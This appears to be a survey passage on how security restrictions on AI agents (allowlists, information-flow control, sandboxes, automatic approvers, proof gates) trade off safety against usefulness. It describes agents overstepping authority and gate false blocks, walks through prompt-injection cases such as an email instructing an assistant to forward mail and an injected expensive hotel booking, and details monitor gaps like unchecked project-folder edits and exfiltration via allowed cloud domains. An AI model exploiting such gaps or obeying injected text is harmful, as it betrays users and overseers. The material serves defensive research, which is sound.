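Boundary-Bench used version 2.1 of Terminal-Bench, which fixed faults in 28 of the 89 tasks (Terminal-Bench, 2026). In nine of those tasks, something the task depended on had changed on the internet since the benchmark was built. Buchanan and colleagues report that the fixes raised some agents' scores by as much as 12 points, nearly the size of the average loss from the restrictions. Faults that affect restricted and unrestricted runs equally mostly cancel out when the two are compared, but faults that interact with the restrictions, like the one in the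 SQLite checker, distort the measured loss.

Three runs per task are too few to rank the bundles closely, so the difference between an 18.0-point loss and an 18.3-point loss is not meaningful. The gap between Grok 4.5 and Claude Sonnet 5 is 11.2 points with a standard error of about 2.4, so it is very unlikely to come from chance variation between runs, though a different set of tasks might change it. The models have also been overtaken. Snorkel AI's *Terminal-Bench 2.1* lists GPT-6 Astra at 87.4% without restrictions, higher than any of the 12 bundles.

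The agents did not know the rules in advance, although an employer could easily provide them. An agent that knew which domains it could reach might skip the refused requests and plan a permitted route from the start. But written rules can also make an agent less useful. *Markdown Is Not a Firewall* (2026) tested four coding agents with and without a file of security rules. Three agents' scores moved by less than 2.5 points, and the fourth lost a third of its score. Because the effect varies by agent, it makes sense to test the instructions on the particular agent before using them to reduce detours.

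The largest gap in Boundary-Bench is that it measures how much the restrictions reduce usefulness, but not how much harm they prevent. The network allowlist probably prevents less harm than its length suggests. *Who Grades the Agent?* (2026), which describes a similar proxy, points out that permitting a domain opens the whole service behind it, because the proxy can read a connection's destination but not its contents. The 205 allowed domains include GitHub and all of Amazon's cloud, where anyone can open an account and receive files, so an agent tricked into stealing data could send it to an attacker's account there.

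The broad range of allowed domains also keeps many tasks possible. Several of the 32 new solutions download a copy of a blocked file from GitHub or Amazon's cloud. Removing those domains would stop stolen data from being sent through them, but it would also make more tasks impossible.

### Writing a separate allowlist for each task

A list made for one task could in principle avoid this conflict, because it would permit only what that task needs. The benchmark in *Who Grades the Agent?* has a separate list of allowed network domains for each task. For the Hugging Face task, such a list would include Hugging Face and could leave out Amazon. But somebody has to write each list, and the work never ends if the tasks keep changing, so the obvious solution is to have an AI model write them.

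*Do Coding Agents Understand Least-Privilege Authorization?*, a paper from May 2026, tested whether current models can limit an agent's permissions to what a task needs. For each of the 120 terminal tasks in its benchmark, AuthBench, the model reads the task, inspects the computer, and writes a policy stating which files the agent may read, change or run. Each task also has a correct set of permissions, reviewed by people. Automatic tests check whether the task can still be completed under the model's policy and whether an attack succeeds.

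In a single policy, the models often left out permissions the task needed and granted others that were unnecessary or sensitive. For example, if an agent has to compress some log files, a model might let it read the whole home folder, including passwords, but leave out permission to run the compression program. The task would then fail, and the agent could still read the passwords. Telling the model to be stricter or more generous would not fix both mistakes.

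Giving the models more time to reason didn't help. Each one made its own type of error more consistently. Some kept writing broad policies that exposed sensitive files, and others kept writing policies too strict for the task to be completed.

The paper attributes this to the model having to find every necessary permission and reject every unnecessary one in a single answer. It proposes two separate steps. The model first reasons through the task and lists every permission it might need, then checks whether each one is justified and whether it is sensitive. This raised success on tasks involving sensitive files by up to 15.8% for models that had been too strict, and attacks succeeded less often with every model tested.

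A task may also have no single correct list of permissions. *Incomparable Minima in Agent Tool Authorization* (2026) examined the permissions that Microsoft and Google publish for their online services. About 30% to 33% of tasks on Microsoft's main interface, and 3.2% of tasks on Google's, had more than one smallest set of permissions that would work, and the alternatives always allowed different operations. For example, an agent might need permission either to read every calendar in a company or to read and edit one person's. Neither option is narrower than the other, so someone has to decide which risk is more acceptable. A model that picks one set while the agent plans to use the other will block a task that either set would have allowed.

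Training may help models restrict permissions without stopping the work. *From Procedures to Permissions* (2026) trained a model to hand out permissions when it delegates work to other agents. It describes one case in detail, in which the team had to decide from satellite images, survey data and legal documents whether a reported boundary change was justified. Before training, the model gave each agent an entire folder and three tools for reading and searching it. After training, it gave each agent one to three named files and a single tool for reading. The team completed all five rounds of the job with the tighter permissions, compared with four before training. This is one chosen example, so it is weak evidence about how often this would happen.

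A different approach is to leave permissions broad and train the agent not to use those it doesn't need. Tu and Tu (2026), in *Task-Conditioned Least-Privilege Learning for Executable Terminal and MCP Agents*, did this with a small open model. They labelled each of 1,500 practice tasks with the authority it required, then rewarded the model for finishing the task and penalised it for using more authority than that. On 500 new tasks, the share of runs that succeeded without breaking the safety rules rose from 64.4% to 98.5%. The share that succeeded but used unnecessary authority fell from 4.6% to 0.8%.

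These figures come from the best of three training attempts. On a smaller set of tasks, that attempt scored 97.6% and the other two about 86%. The tasks were also synthetic, and Tu and Tu had to decide in advance how much authority was enough for each one, which is the step that was hard for AuthBench's models. Tu and Tu recommend this kind of training as an additional layer and say it does not replace permission checks or a locked-down machine.

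## Assistants barred from acting on untrusted text

An assistant that handles email or browses the web reads text written by strangers, and that text may contain an attacker's instructions. In a prompt injection, the AI model follows those instructions as if its user had given them.

A fixed allowlist of tools or web addresses gives limited protection, because an attacker can misuse a tool that the user needs. For example, an assistant that is allowed to send email for its user can be tricked into sending the user's private email to the attacker. Researchers have therefore built restrictions that depend on what the assistant has already read. The main technique is information-flow control, which dates from the 1970s.

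### Labels, and the rule that uses them

Costa, Köpf and colleagues (2025), in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control*, built a version for AI assistants called FIDES. Microsoft (2026), where they work, has since added it to its Agent Framework as an experimental feature. The basic method has four steps:

1. Each piece of data gets a label when it enters the system. The user's request is trusted, and an email from an outsider is untrusted. A second label records who may read the data.
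2. The labels spread. Anything the model produces gets the strictest label among its inputs, so one untrusted email in a pile of ten makes a summary of the pile untrusted.
3. The model's context, meaning everything it has in front of it when it chooses an action, follows the same rule. Once the model has seen untrusted text, its context becomes untrusted and stays that way.
4. Before each action, ordinary software compares the labels with a policy. A consequential action, such as making a payment, needs a trusted context. Sending data out can also be acceptable if every recipient is already entitled to read it. Harmless actions, such as searching a calendar, always go ahead.

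The software in step 4 contains no AI model, so an attacker can't use persuasive text to get an exception. But it also doesn't check whether the untrusted text is malicious, so a harmless newsletter makes the context untrusted just as an attack would. Every useful action that the rule then stops is a false block.

### One email task

Costa and colleagues give the example of a user who asks an assistant to summarise recent emails about Project X and send the summary to a manager. One of the emails contains an instruction to forward the top message in the mailbox to an outside address. Suppose the manager didn't receive the original emails.

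With only the four steps above, the assistant's context becomes untrusted when it opens the emails. It writes the summary and tries to send it to the manager, but the software blocks this because the context is untrusted and the manager isn't on the list of permitted readers. This stops the attack, but it also prevents the assistant from completing the task, and would do so even if there were no attack.

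FIDES can complete the task by hiding the emails from the main model, which makes the decisions. The software stores the emails' text in variables and shows the main model only the variables' names. The main model passes those names to a second, quarantined model, which can read the emails but has no tools. The quarantined model's summary goes into another variable, and the main model sends that variable's contents to the manager. Since the main model never saw the emails, its context is still trusted and the software allows it to send the message. The attacker might still corrupt the summary, but can't redirect it or start a different action.

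Hiding works here because the assistant can choose its actions without reading the emails. Costa and colleagues call such a task data-independent. If the user instead asks the assistant to complete today's items in a to-do app, the assistant has to read the items to choose its tools. It can reveal the hidden text, but then its context becomes untrusted and the software blocks any consequential item on the list. Sometimes the quarantined model can avoid this by giving the main model an answer in a very narrow format, such as a choice from a fixed set of categories. If no such answer is enough, the assistant can't complete the task unless a person steps in.

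Hiding untrusted text in variables also makes the assistant's work harder. When Costa and colleagues switched off the policy checks but kept the variables, task completion was 6.3% lower than with a basic agent.

### How far the labels spread

Restrictive labels tend to accumulate during a long job, a problem known as label creep. *The Limits of Information-Flow Control Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (Gregory, Domico and colleagues, 2026) simulated it without a language model. The simulation generated thousands of random tasks, divided the tool calls among several agents, and measured the share of calls that introduced a sensitive label or were made under one.

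In tasks with 20 tool calls, 4 of them sensitive, sending every message through a central coordinator raised the share of affected calls by about five percentage points compared with letting agents talk directly, because the coordinator picks up labels from every agent and passes them on. Giving all the sensitive tools to a few agents helped contain the labels, but no arrangement stopped them from spreading. Gregory and colleagues conclude that systems also need a safe way to remove labels. Their measure, like permissiveness, doesn't show how many tasks would fail.

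### Completion with at most k approvals

As noted earlier, the reported loss of up to 30% on AgentDojo came from comparing agents that got unequal human help. Kolluri and colleagues replaced that comparison with a measure that holds human help constant:

**completion at k = tasks completed with at most k approvals each / all tasks attempted**

Suppose an agent attempts four tasks. It completes one without approvals, one with a single approval and one with three approvals, and it fails the last. If k is the maximum number of approvals allowed per task, its completion rate is 25% at k = 0, 50% at k = 1 and 75% at k = 3.

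Kolluri and colleagues tested four designs on AgentDojo:

- **Basic** has no labels and asks a person before every consequential action.
- **Basic-IFC** is the same agent with labels, and it asks only when an action would break the rule.
- **FIDES** also hides untrusted text in variables.
- **PRUDENTIA** is built on FIDES, but the agent knows the rule and the labels, and it has to justify revealing a variable before it does so.

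The last column of the table gives the total number of approvals on completed tasks.

| Model and design | No approvals | At most one | Unlimited | Total approvals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3-mini, Basic | 24.3% | 54.4% | 62.5% | 48.2 |
| o3-mini, Basic-IFC | 35.5% | 58.8% | 62.5% | 32.4 |
| o3-mini, FIDES | 50.1% | 60.8% | 64.3% | 18.8 |
| o3-mini, PRUDENTIA | 59.1% | 66.1% | 69.8% | 16.4 |
| GPT-5, Basic | 35.1% | 63.2% | 72.3% | 52.0 |
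| GPT-5, Basic-IFC | 43.4% | 66.2% | 72.3% | 40.4 |
| GPT-5, FIDES | 57.1% | 72.7% | 78.9% | 41.3 |
| GPT-5, PRUDENTIA | 72.7% | 79.5% | 80.0% | 7.3 |

With o3-mini, the share of tasks completed without approvals rises from 24.3% for Basic to 59.1% for PRUDENTIA. By this measure, information-flow control makes the agent more useful, because the alternative is an agent that must ask for approval before every consequential action.

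The results in the table can also be compared with an undefended agent that runs unsupervised, which is the older, harsher comparison. Basic with unlimited approvals stands in for that agent. Against it, Basic-IFC without approvals loses 27.0 points on o3-mini and 28.9 on GPT-5, close to the figure from earlier work. PRUDENTIA loses only 3.4 points on o3-mini and nothing measurable on GPT-5. Even by this harsher measure, a better agent design recovered almost all of the loss on these tasks.

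GPT-4o, the only one of the four models tested that isn't a reasoning model, is an exception. Without approvals, it completed 42.5% of tasks with PRUDENTIA and 50.3% with FIDES. With unlimited approvals, it completed fewer tasks with either design than with Basic, where it completed 72.2%. The extra mechanisms seem to hinder a model that plans less well.

PRUDENTIA can also ask the user to endorse an email, which relabels it as trusted. For a harmless email listing ten tasks that each require a consequential action, one endorsement replaces the ten approvals an agent would need if it simply read the email. Users may also answer more carefully when they are asked less often, since people who face many prompts start approving them without much thought. But if a user endorses an email without noticing an attack in it, the attacker's instructions enter a trusted context.

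Kolluri and colleagues simulated the approvals in these experiments by running the tasks without attacks and assuming a person would approve every action that broke the rule. They point out that labels can replace approvals only as a defence against attacks. A person who checks each outgoing email might notice that the model has chosen the wrong recipient, an error the label check would miss.

PRUDENTIA also uses many more tokens. On GPT-4o, the only model with cost estimates, it cost about 4 to 10 times as much per task as Basic-IFC, depending on the type of task. That is still only 4 to 6 cents per task, and Kolluri and colleagues hadn't yet tried to reduce the cost.

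### A rule about the context and a rule about the arguments

The choice of rule can matter as much as the design of the agent. In *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems*, Palumbo, Choudhary and colleagues (2026) tested two policies on AgentDojo's 97 tasks, enforcing both with the same software, FORGE. They ran each task five times with GPT-4o and without an attack. In the configurations below, the agent saw the user's request again after each batch of tool results, which helps it stay on task.

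| Enforcement | Tasks completed | Loss in points | Attacks that succeeded |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 83.7% | – | 14.1% |
| Allowlist of tools chosen from the request | 73.4% | 10.3 | 3.1% |
| Provenance policy | 62.5% | 21.2 | 0.9% |
| Information-flow policy from FIDES | 33.2% | 50.5 | 0.6% |

The information-flow policy applies to the whole context, so one untrusted document is enough to block later consequential actions. The provenance policy depends on where the details of each action came from. Suppose a user asks the assistant to read a supplier's notes and email a summary to a colleague, whose address is in the request. After the assistant reads the notes, the information-flow policy blocks the email. The provenance policy permits it because the address came from the user, but would block an email to a different address taken from the notes.

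FORGE also checks that the user asked for this type of action, so a request for a summary doesn't authorise a deletion. Some requests identify their target indirectly. If a user asks the assistant to delete the largest file, FORGE identifies that file from the file listing and allows the assistant to delete only that file.

Almost all of the loss came from runs in which FORGE refused something. Under the information-flow policy, it refused at least once in 287 of 485 runs, and the agent completed the task in only 10 of those 287. Under the provenance policy, it refused at least once in 151 runs, and the agent completed the task in 36 of them. In runs without a refusal, the agent completed about 76% of tasks under the information-flow policy and 80% under the provenance policy, not far below the 83.7% it completed with no enforcement.

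Palumbo and colleagues got the 33.2% by applying FIDES's policy to an ordinary agent that doesn't hide text in variables, so it is not a fair score for FIDES as a whole. That agent is much like Basic-IFC, which completed 38.4% of tasks without approvals on GPT-4o in Kolluri and colleagues' tests, compared with 50.3% for FIDES with its variables. The 50.5-point loss also comes from the unequal comparison described above, since nobody was available to approve the refused actions.

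The provenance policy still lowered the task completion rate by 21.2 points. Some legitimate tasks depend on details that appear only in untrusted text, such as the account number on an emailed invoice, and the policy would probably block them. During attacks, the loss was only 8.7 points, because the attacks reduced the unprotected agent's completion rate to 72.5%.

A finer rule also leaves more room for gaps. In one attack, the injected text told the agent to book the most expensive hotel in Paris for certain dates. The user had asked for a hotel on those dates, and the expensive one was in a trusted catalogue, so the provenance policy permitted the booking. The policy could not check the user's price limit. This happened in only three runs, all without the repeated request.

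### Tasks whose next step depends on what the assistant reads

AgentDojo understates how much usefulness most of these restrictions would take away in many real jobs, because very few of its tasks require replanning. AgentDyn's tasks all require it, and they also involve more tools and average 7.1 steps, compared with 3.5 in AgentDojo.

A typical obstacle is a shop that asks for a verification code at checkout and sends the code by email. A request to buy a shirt doesn't suggest that the assistant will need to open the mailbox. Tool Filter chooses its allowlist from the request, so it tends to leave out a tool the task needs, which explains its 45-point loss on AgentDyn with GPT-4o. Palumbo and colleagues tested the same kind of filter with the same model on AgentDojo, and without the repeated request it lost only 6.6 points.

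Defences that can revise their permissions along the way did somewhat better, but they still lost a lot. Li and colleagues tested two of them with GPT-4o, which completed 53.3% of the tasks undefended:

- DRIFT makes a plan at the start and has a validator that can approve departures from it. The agent completed 30.0% of tasks.
- Progent updates the agent's access to tools as the work proceeds. The agent completed 6.7%, because small errors in the permissions built up until almost every useful tool was blocked.

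Progent did better with Gemini 2.5 Pro, at 25.0%. With only 60 tasks, each one counts for 1.7 percentage points, so small differences between defences mean little.

Another approach leaves the agent's permissions alone and scans incoming text for instructions to remove. Two of the three detectors that Li and colleagues tested did as badly as the strict restrictions. A GPT-4o agent completed none of the tasks with one and 10% with the other. AgentDyn's web pages and emails contain helpful instructions, such as a request to log in first, and neither detector could distinguish these from attacks. The third preserved task completion when there was no attack, but 27% of attacks succeeded.

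*The Landscape of Prompt Injection Threats in LLM Agents* (2026) reviewed 41 publications on defences and found that most of the defences can't support tasks that depend on context.

WASP, a test for web-browsing agents, is at the other extreme. The user only wants to post a comment or upvote a post, and the agent can do both without reading what anyone has written. Kolluri and colleagues found that PRUDENTIA needed no approvals on WASP and blocked every attack. It also completed more tasks than the basic agent in almost every comparison. On the Reddit tasks with o3-mini, for example, completion rose from 25.0% to 58.3%, because the injected instructions often distracted the basic agent and PRUDENTIA never read them.

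### Losses from not knowing the rule

Part of the loss in these experiments arose because most of the assistants, like the coding agents in Boundary-Bench, had no advance notice of the rule and so sometimes chose a forbidden route when a permitted one was available.

Summers, Raghunath and colleagues (2026), in *Environment Steering*, separated the two effects by keeping the rules the same and changing only what happened after a violation. They ran an open model, Qwen3 235B, on AgentDyn with attacks under way. Attacks almost never succeeded in any of the three versions, but task completion varied enormously:

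| What happens when the agent breaks a rule | Change in completion, compared with no defence |
|---|---|
| The run ends | −36.2 points |
| The agent learns only that it has violated a security policy | −10.5 points |
| The agent learns which rule it broke and which data it may use | +6.5 points |

The rules alone can't explain a loss of 10.5 points if the same rules with a better error message produce a gain. However, the 6.5-point gain probably overstates the benefit of explaining a restriction. An AI model wrote separate rules for each task, and some of the error messages nearly restate the task. One is an instruction to buy the shirt from the order history, which is what the user had asked for. Such reminders might also help an undefended agent. The attacks matter too, because a message that arrives just as an agent starts to follow an attacker's instructions can bring it back to its real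 task.

Kolluri and colleagues' results allow a similar comparison without attacks. FIDES and PRUDENTIA enforce the same rule, but only PRUDENTIA's agent is told what it is. Without approvals, PRUDENTIA's completion rate was higher than FIDES's by 9.0 points on o3-mini, 6.2 on o4-mini and 15.6 on GPT-5, but 7.8 points lower on GPT-4o. PRUDENTIA's agent also has a planning tool and worked examples, so knowledge of the rule isn't the only difference. It uses them mainly to avoid revealing text it doesn't need to read.

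Explaining a refusal helps only if the agent still has a permitted way to finish the task. Palumbo and colleagues also used FORGE to enforce an airline's written rules on customer-service agents, and it gave them the reason when it blocked an action. FORGE blocked at least one action in 68 of the 600 runs, and the agents still completed the task in 52 of those. Overall success rose from 74.7% to 81.5%. An agent that tries to change a booking without the customer's confirmation can go back and ask for it. An assistant with an untrusted context usually has no comparable option, which probably explains why so few runs recovered under the information-flow policy.

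### Who supplies the labels and the rules

Information-flow control needs accurate labels, which ordinary web pages don't have. A page in an online shop may contain the shop's own prices, reviews by strangers and the customer's saved card details. Labelling the whole page as trusted could let a malicious review trigger a purchase, but labelling it as untrusted means the assistant needs approval for every purchase.

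Zverev, Kim and colleagues (2026) solve this in *SPIDES* by having the website's operator label each part of the page, so the assistant can see the prices while the reviews stay hidden. They built 28 linked websites with complete labels and wrote 56 tasks for them, 22 of which require moving information between sites. Across five recent models, assistants completed 67.1% to 86.1% of the tasks. No attack succeeded, even when the attacker could dictate the model's response to any untrusted text. At the same level of security and with at most eight approvals, assistants using SPIDES completed more tasks on every model than those using either of two earlier browser defences.

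Those results depend on website operators labeling the content on their pages, which they have barely begun to do. SPIDES treats everything as untrusted on a site whose operator the user doesn't trust. On a trusted site, it treats any unlabeled part as trusted, so if the operator forgets to label the reviews, the assistant is exposed to any malicious instructions in them.

A mistake in writing the rules can also block tasks that nobody meant to forbid. Palumbo and colleagues had an AI model translate the airline's written policy into formal rules five times, then tried each version on three new tasks. Two versions did as well as rules written by hand. Another blocked a legitimate cancellation in all five attempts, because the model had misread a condition that applies only to insurance claims as covering every cancellation. The error passed the checks on the translation because the conversations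 used for checking happened to contain no cancellation that the airline should have allowed.

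## Approval prompts for coding agents

When a commercial coding agent lacks permission for an action, it can usually ask the user to approve or refuse the action, an option the agents in Boundary-Bench did not have. A missing permission therefore rarely makes a task impossible, but the request takes up the user's attention, and the work stops until somebody answers.

Claude Code could originally read files freely but had to ask for approval before changing a file or running most commands, according to Anthropic's *Beyond permission prompts* (2025). Only a few harmless commands, such as those that display text, were exempt.

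### How a sandbox reduces the number of prompts

A sandbox replaces many approval prompts with fixed limits on files and network access, similar to those at the strictest level of Boundary-Bench. A prompt appears only when the agent tries to exceed the sandbox's limits, and the user can grant an exception immediately.

Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* reports that Claude Code's sandbox cut permission prompts by 84%, but gives no sample size or period. OpenAI has published a different measure, the share of actions that need approval. In *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight*, Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2026) show a snapshot of 10,000 actions taken by Codex inside the company, of which 9,280 stayed within the sandbox and 720, or 7.2%, needed approval. They call the snapshot illustrative and warn that the ratio depends on the work and the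 settings.

The 84% figure is a fall in prompts and the 7.2% figure is a share of actions, so they can't be compared directly. If both held for the same agent, 45% of its actions would have needed approval without a sandbox, because an 84% cut from 45% leaves 7.2%.

### Attention and waiting in a typical session

The attention that prompts take up in a session is a simple product:

**attention = actions × share needing approval × seconds per approval**

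*TraceLab* (Zhu, Jacob and colleagues, 2026) measured the number of actions per session using logs from 43 developers who used Claude Code and Codex. A session averaged 101 tool calls, such as commands, file reads and edits. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) measured the time per approval by having volunteers judge requests from a simulated agent. The median answer to a plain prompt took 16.3 seconds.

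Waiting time also depends on how long the agent can work between prompts. In the logs, the average user request took 4.3 minutes and 10.8 tool calls, or about one call every 24 seconds. The table combines these figures for a session of 100 actions and adds an hour when the user is away from the keyboard.

| | Without a sandbox | With a sandbox |
|---|---|---|
| Actions needing approval | 45% | 7.2% |
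| Attention per 100 actions | 12 minutes | 2 minutes |
| Average work between prompts | 53 seconds | 5.5 minutes |
| Time lost in an hour's absence | 59 minutes | 54.5 minutes |

The sandbox saves most of the attention users spend on prompts, but it barely reduces the time the agent spends waiting for them. An agent left alone works until its first request, then waits for the user to return, so making prompts six times less frequent adds less than five minutes of work in the hour. To keep working through the user's lunch break, the agent would need to go an hour or more without asking.

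These inputs come from different people and products, so the results are rough. Sixteen seconds is probably too high an estimate for someone who clicks "approve" by reflex. The average session is also unrepresentative, since the median session has 25 tool calls and the longest 1% have at least 1,438. At these rates, each of those longest sessions would produce more than 100 prompts even with a sandbox.

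The formula also leaves out the effect of having to stay available for prompts. Pu, Cai and colleagues (2026) interviewed 12 daily users of agents for *Too Long to Watch, Too Short to Leave*. The participants felt they were wasting time if they watched the agent, but switching to something else broke up their attention, and they couldn't predict how long a run would take. Two minutes of approvals spread over an afternoon may therefore disrupt the user's work more than two minutes of approvals in a row.

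### Automatic approvers

Both companies now offer an AI model that answers approval requests in the user's place. In OpenAI's snapshot, the reviewing model approved 713 of the 720 requests and refused 7. The agent found a safer approach after 4 of the refusals and stopped to ask the user after the other 3. If the agent takes one action every 24 seconds, 3 stops in 10,000 actions works out to one interruption about every 22 hours of work.

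Anthropic calls its version auto mode, and its *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) announced it as the default for individual and team plans from August. Its *How we built Claude Code auto mode* explains the design. Read-only tools and edits inside the project folder skip the check. Most other actions go to a quick filter that errs towards blocking, and anything it flags gets a slower review by a model that reasons about the case.

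The companies measured false blocks on their own employees' work:

| Automatic approver | Harmless actions blocked | Sample |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's reviewer | 0.9% | Requests to leave the sandbox that users had approved, March 2026 |
| Anthropic's quick filter alone | 8.5% | 10,000 real tool calls |
| Anthropic's filter and slower review | 0.4% | The same 10,000 calls |

OpenAI calculated its 0.9% by counting every request that a user approved as harmless. Some of those users may have approved too readily, in which case a few of the blocks were correct. OpenAI's reviewer refuses 0.07% of all actions, including those inside the sandbox. Anthropic's slower review reduces false blocks but lets more harm through. Of 52 real actions that went beyond what the user wanted, the full system missed 17%, compared with 6.6% for the quick filter alone. With so few cases, the full system's true miss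 rate could be anywhere from about 9% to 30%.

A false block from an automatic approver usually has little effect, because the agent receives the reason and tries something else. Anthropic says this typically takes one retry. But after three blocks in a row, or twenty in a session, the system prompts the user. If the agent is running without a user interface, the program ends instead, so a run of false blocks can make an unattended task fail.

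### An independent test with unclear instructions

Ji, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring the Permission Gate*, tested auto mode that April and found a far higher rate of false blocks. They wrote 128 requests for four kinds of maintenance work: deleting old code branches, cancelling jobs on a shared cluster, restarting services and deleting stored files. The requests varied in how precisely they named the target, how many things they covered and how risky the setting was. For example, a user might ask the agent to clean up an old job for a certain ticket on a cluster that also held similarly named jobs the agent had no authority to cancel. A fixed rule determined which targets the user had authorised.

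The agent attempted 253 actions that changed something, and 111 of them were within its authority. Auto mode blocked 22 of those 111, or 19.8%. It blocked 31.9% of the authorised actions that reached the classifier (the filter and the slower review). These rates are about 50 and 80 times Anthropic's 0.4%. Auto mode blocked 9.2% of all authorised actions in low-risk settings and 34.8% in high-risk ones. Thirteen of the 22 false blocks came from restarting services, where the agent often retried a blocked command and each retry was counted separately.

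Auto mode also let through 115 of the 142 unauthorised actions. In 51 of those cases the agent had edited a file in the project folder, which the classifier never checks.

Despite the false blocks, the agent safely completed 42 of the 128 tasks with auto mode and 38 with all checks off, a difference well within the noise of a single run. The false blocks probably made some tasks fail, while correct blocks let others finish safely.

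### Why ordinary work gives a much lower rate

The same approver can produce both rates, because most of what a coding agent does is plainly harmless. Suppose the approver wrongly blocks 30% of harmless actions when the agent's authority is unclear, but only 0.1% of the rest. If 1% of the harmless actions in ordinary work are unclear, the overall rate is:

**0.01 × 30% + 0.99 × 0.1% ≈ 0.4%**

On a test made entirely of unclear cases, the rate is 30%. These inputs are invented, but they show that the two measurements needn't contradict each other. Ji and colleagues also say their rates are not comparable with those from production traffic.

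Unclear cases are especially hard for this classifier because Anthropic shows it the user's messages and the agent's commands but not the results of those commands. Anthropic withholds the results so that an attacker can't influence the classifier with text planted in a file, but this also means the classifier can't use a job list to check who owns which job. That matters much more when the agent is cancelling jobs on a shared cluster than when it is running tests. A team whose agent mostly does work like cancelling shared jobs can expect a false-block rate well above 0.4%.

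### Approval fatigue

Claude Code users approve 97% of permission prompts, according to Anthropic, up from an earlier figure of 93%. They reject 39% of the plans the agent presents for a whole piece of work. Users evidently read some requests, although a plan also gives them more to disagree with than a single command does.

To find out how much protection the prompts gave, Anthropic hired 1,053 testers through a research vendor. The testers knew only that they were in a coding study. Partway through each session, the software replaced one prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused it. Testers caught about 17% of these commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. Auto mode blocked 89% of the same commands.

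Anthropic had a product to promote, and the testers had less reason to be careful than developers working on their own code. Two smaller experiments had better results. In one, reported in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026), people outside the software industry supervised an assistant through a simulated day of errands.

| Study | Requests per person | Requests that deserved refusal | Share of those refused |
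|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Often dozens | 1 | 13.6% |
| Hossain and colleagues, plain prompt | 12 | 6 | 45.0% |
| Yan, approval of every action | 18 | 7 | 59.6% |

People refused more when bad requests were common. This pattern is only suggestive, because the studies also differed in what counted as bad. Yan's bad requests, for example, included buying a $25 lounge pass. In real work, dangerous requests are probably rarer than in any of these studies.

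More informative prompts reduce unsafe approvals, but they take longer to answer. When Hossain and colleagues added the user's original instructions and a summary of the action's consequences, the approval rate for unsafe requests fell from 55.0% to 24.2%. The median decision time rose from 16.3 to 33.2 seconds, and people refused 14.2% of harmless requests, up from 8.3%.

Asking less often may not make people more careful. Yan let one group set rules in advance for spending, sending, deleting and reading private data. This group received an average of 10.9 prompts, compared with 18 in the group asked to approve every action, but approved 66.8% of the overreaching actions they were asked about, compared with 40.3% in the other group. They also didn't reliably spend less time overall, because they mostly chose the rule "ask".

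Outside experiments, many users stop reading the prompts or turn them off. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 203 developers and found that 64% often approved at least one type of action without close review. Even among those who carefully reviewed most or all of the agent's code, 61% did. Anthropic reports that a quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions start with permission checks bypassed. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents mishandling files, and in 80 of them the user had set the agent to approve everything automatically.

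### When a rare refusal justifies the prompts

Approval prompts can be useful even when the user approves 97% of requests. If the 3% the user refuses are exactly the harmful ones, the prompts have worked perfectly. Their usefulness depends on the share of harmful requests the user catches and how much damage each would have done.

Suppose one request in 1,000 would cause serious damage. A user who takes 16.3 seconds per request and catches every harmful one spends 4.5 hours reviewing 1,000 requests to prevent one accident, which is well worth it if the accident is the loss of a production database. At the testers' catch rate of 13.6%, preventing one accident takes 33 hours, and at 5% it takes 91. Tired users also answer faster. At two seconds per request and a 5% catch rate, preventing one accident takes about 11 hours, which could still be worthwhile if the accident is bad enough.

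Whether prompts are worth keeping then depends on what would replace them. Even a poor reviewer prevents some harm compared with no checks at all, but the testers added little beyond what an automatic approver caught. They caught 6 of the 116 dangerous commands that auto mode let through. Anthropic also compared real sessions that its safety systems had flagged for review, and found serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for in 6.3% of manually approved sessions and 2.4% of auto mode sessions. Users chose their own mode, so differences in their work may explain part of that gap.

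The argument for human approval is strongest when the agent's authority is unclear, because the user may know whether a job is theirs to cancel and the classifier often can't determine this. Ji and colleagues didn't test human approvers on their tasks, so we don't know how many of the 115 missed actions a person would have stopped. Anthropic says auto mode is arguably a step backwards for someone who reviews every action carefully, and advises against replacing such review with it on high-stakes infrastructure.

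Many developers want prompts mainly where a refusal would matter. In Wu and colleagues' survey, 65% wanted the agent to check in before changing critical, production or security-sensitive code. For *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 practitioners and surveyed 115. They found that people set their firmest limits around sensitive data, privileged access, destructive actions and anything outside the task. They also warn against treating repeated approvals as a lasting preference, since the user may only have been tired. A tool that learned from such approvals would stop asking about actions the user had approved without reading the prompts.

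## Code accepted only with a machine-checked proof

The strictest default-deny gate lets a program run only if it comes with a mathematical proof that it meets a written specification, and a small trusted program, the checker, has accepted that proof. This replaces the judgement of a person answering an approval prompt, who often has only seconds to decide whether a command is safe. Nobody needs to trust the program's author or understand how the author found the proof.

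The usefulness lost consists of the tasks for which a system can write correct code but can't prove it correct. In the loss formula, a task is foreclosed if nobody can write a specification for it. If a proof exists but the system doesn't find it, the failure counts toward the detour cost.

### From packet filters to AI gatekeepers

In the 1990s, computer scientists proposed a system called proof-carrying code. An operating system's kernel, the core program that controls the machine, publishes a safety policy. Anyone who wants to run code inside the kernel must attach a machine-checkable proof that the code obeys the policy.

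Early tests used packet filters, small programs that sort network traffic. A kernel can run an untrusted filter safely by checking its memory accesses at run time, but the checks slow the filter down. A filter already proved safe doesn't need them, so researchers could use hand-tuned filters that ran much faster than other safe ones. The proof requirement therefore improved performance for the few programs that met it. Its designers acknowledged that producing the proofs was the main practical difficulty.

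In *Provably safe systems*, Tegmark and Omohundro (2023) propose applying the idea to advanced AI. They argue that even a system nobody understands could be required to prove that each action it recommends is safe. They assume that people can precisely model the physical, digital and social systems that the actions affect. If nobody has modelled the effects of a useful action, the AI can't prove it safe and the gate blocks it.

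*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (David Dalrymple et al., 2024) sets looser requirements. The guarantee can be an upper limit on the probability of breaking the specification, and the model of the world needs only as much detail as the specification and setting require. But the model should, where feasible, overestimate an action's possible effects. A gate that uses such a model would block some harmless actions, for the same reason that worst-case shields do.

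### One function and its proof

This function finds the largest number in a list `a` of `n` whole numbers:

```
largest(a)
  requires  n ≥ 1
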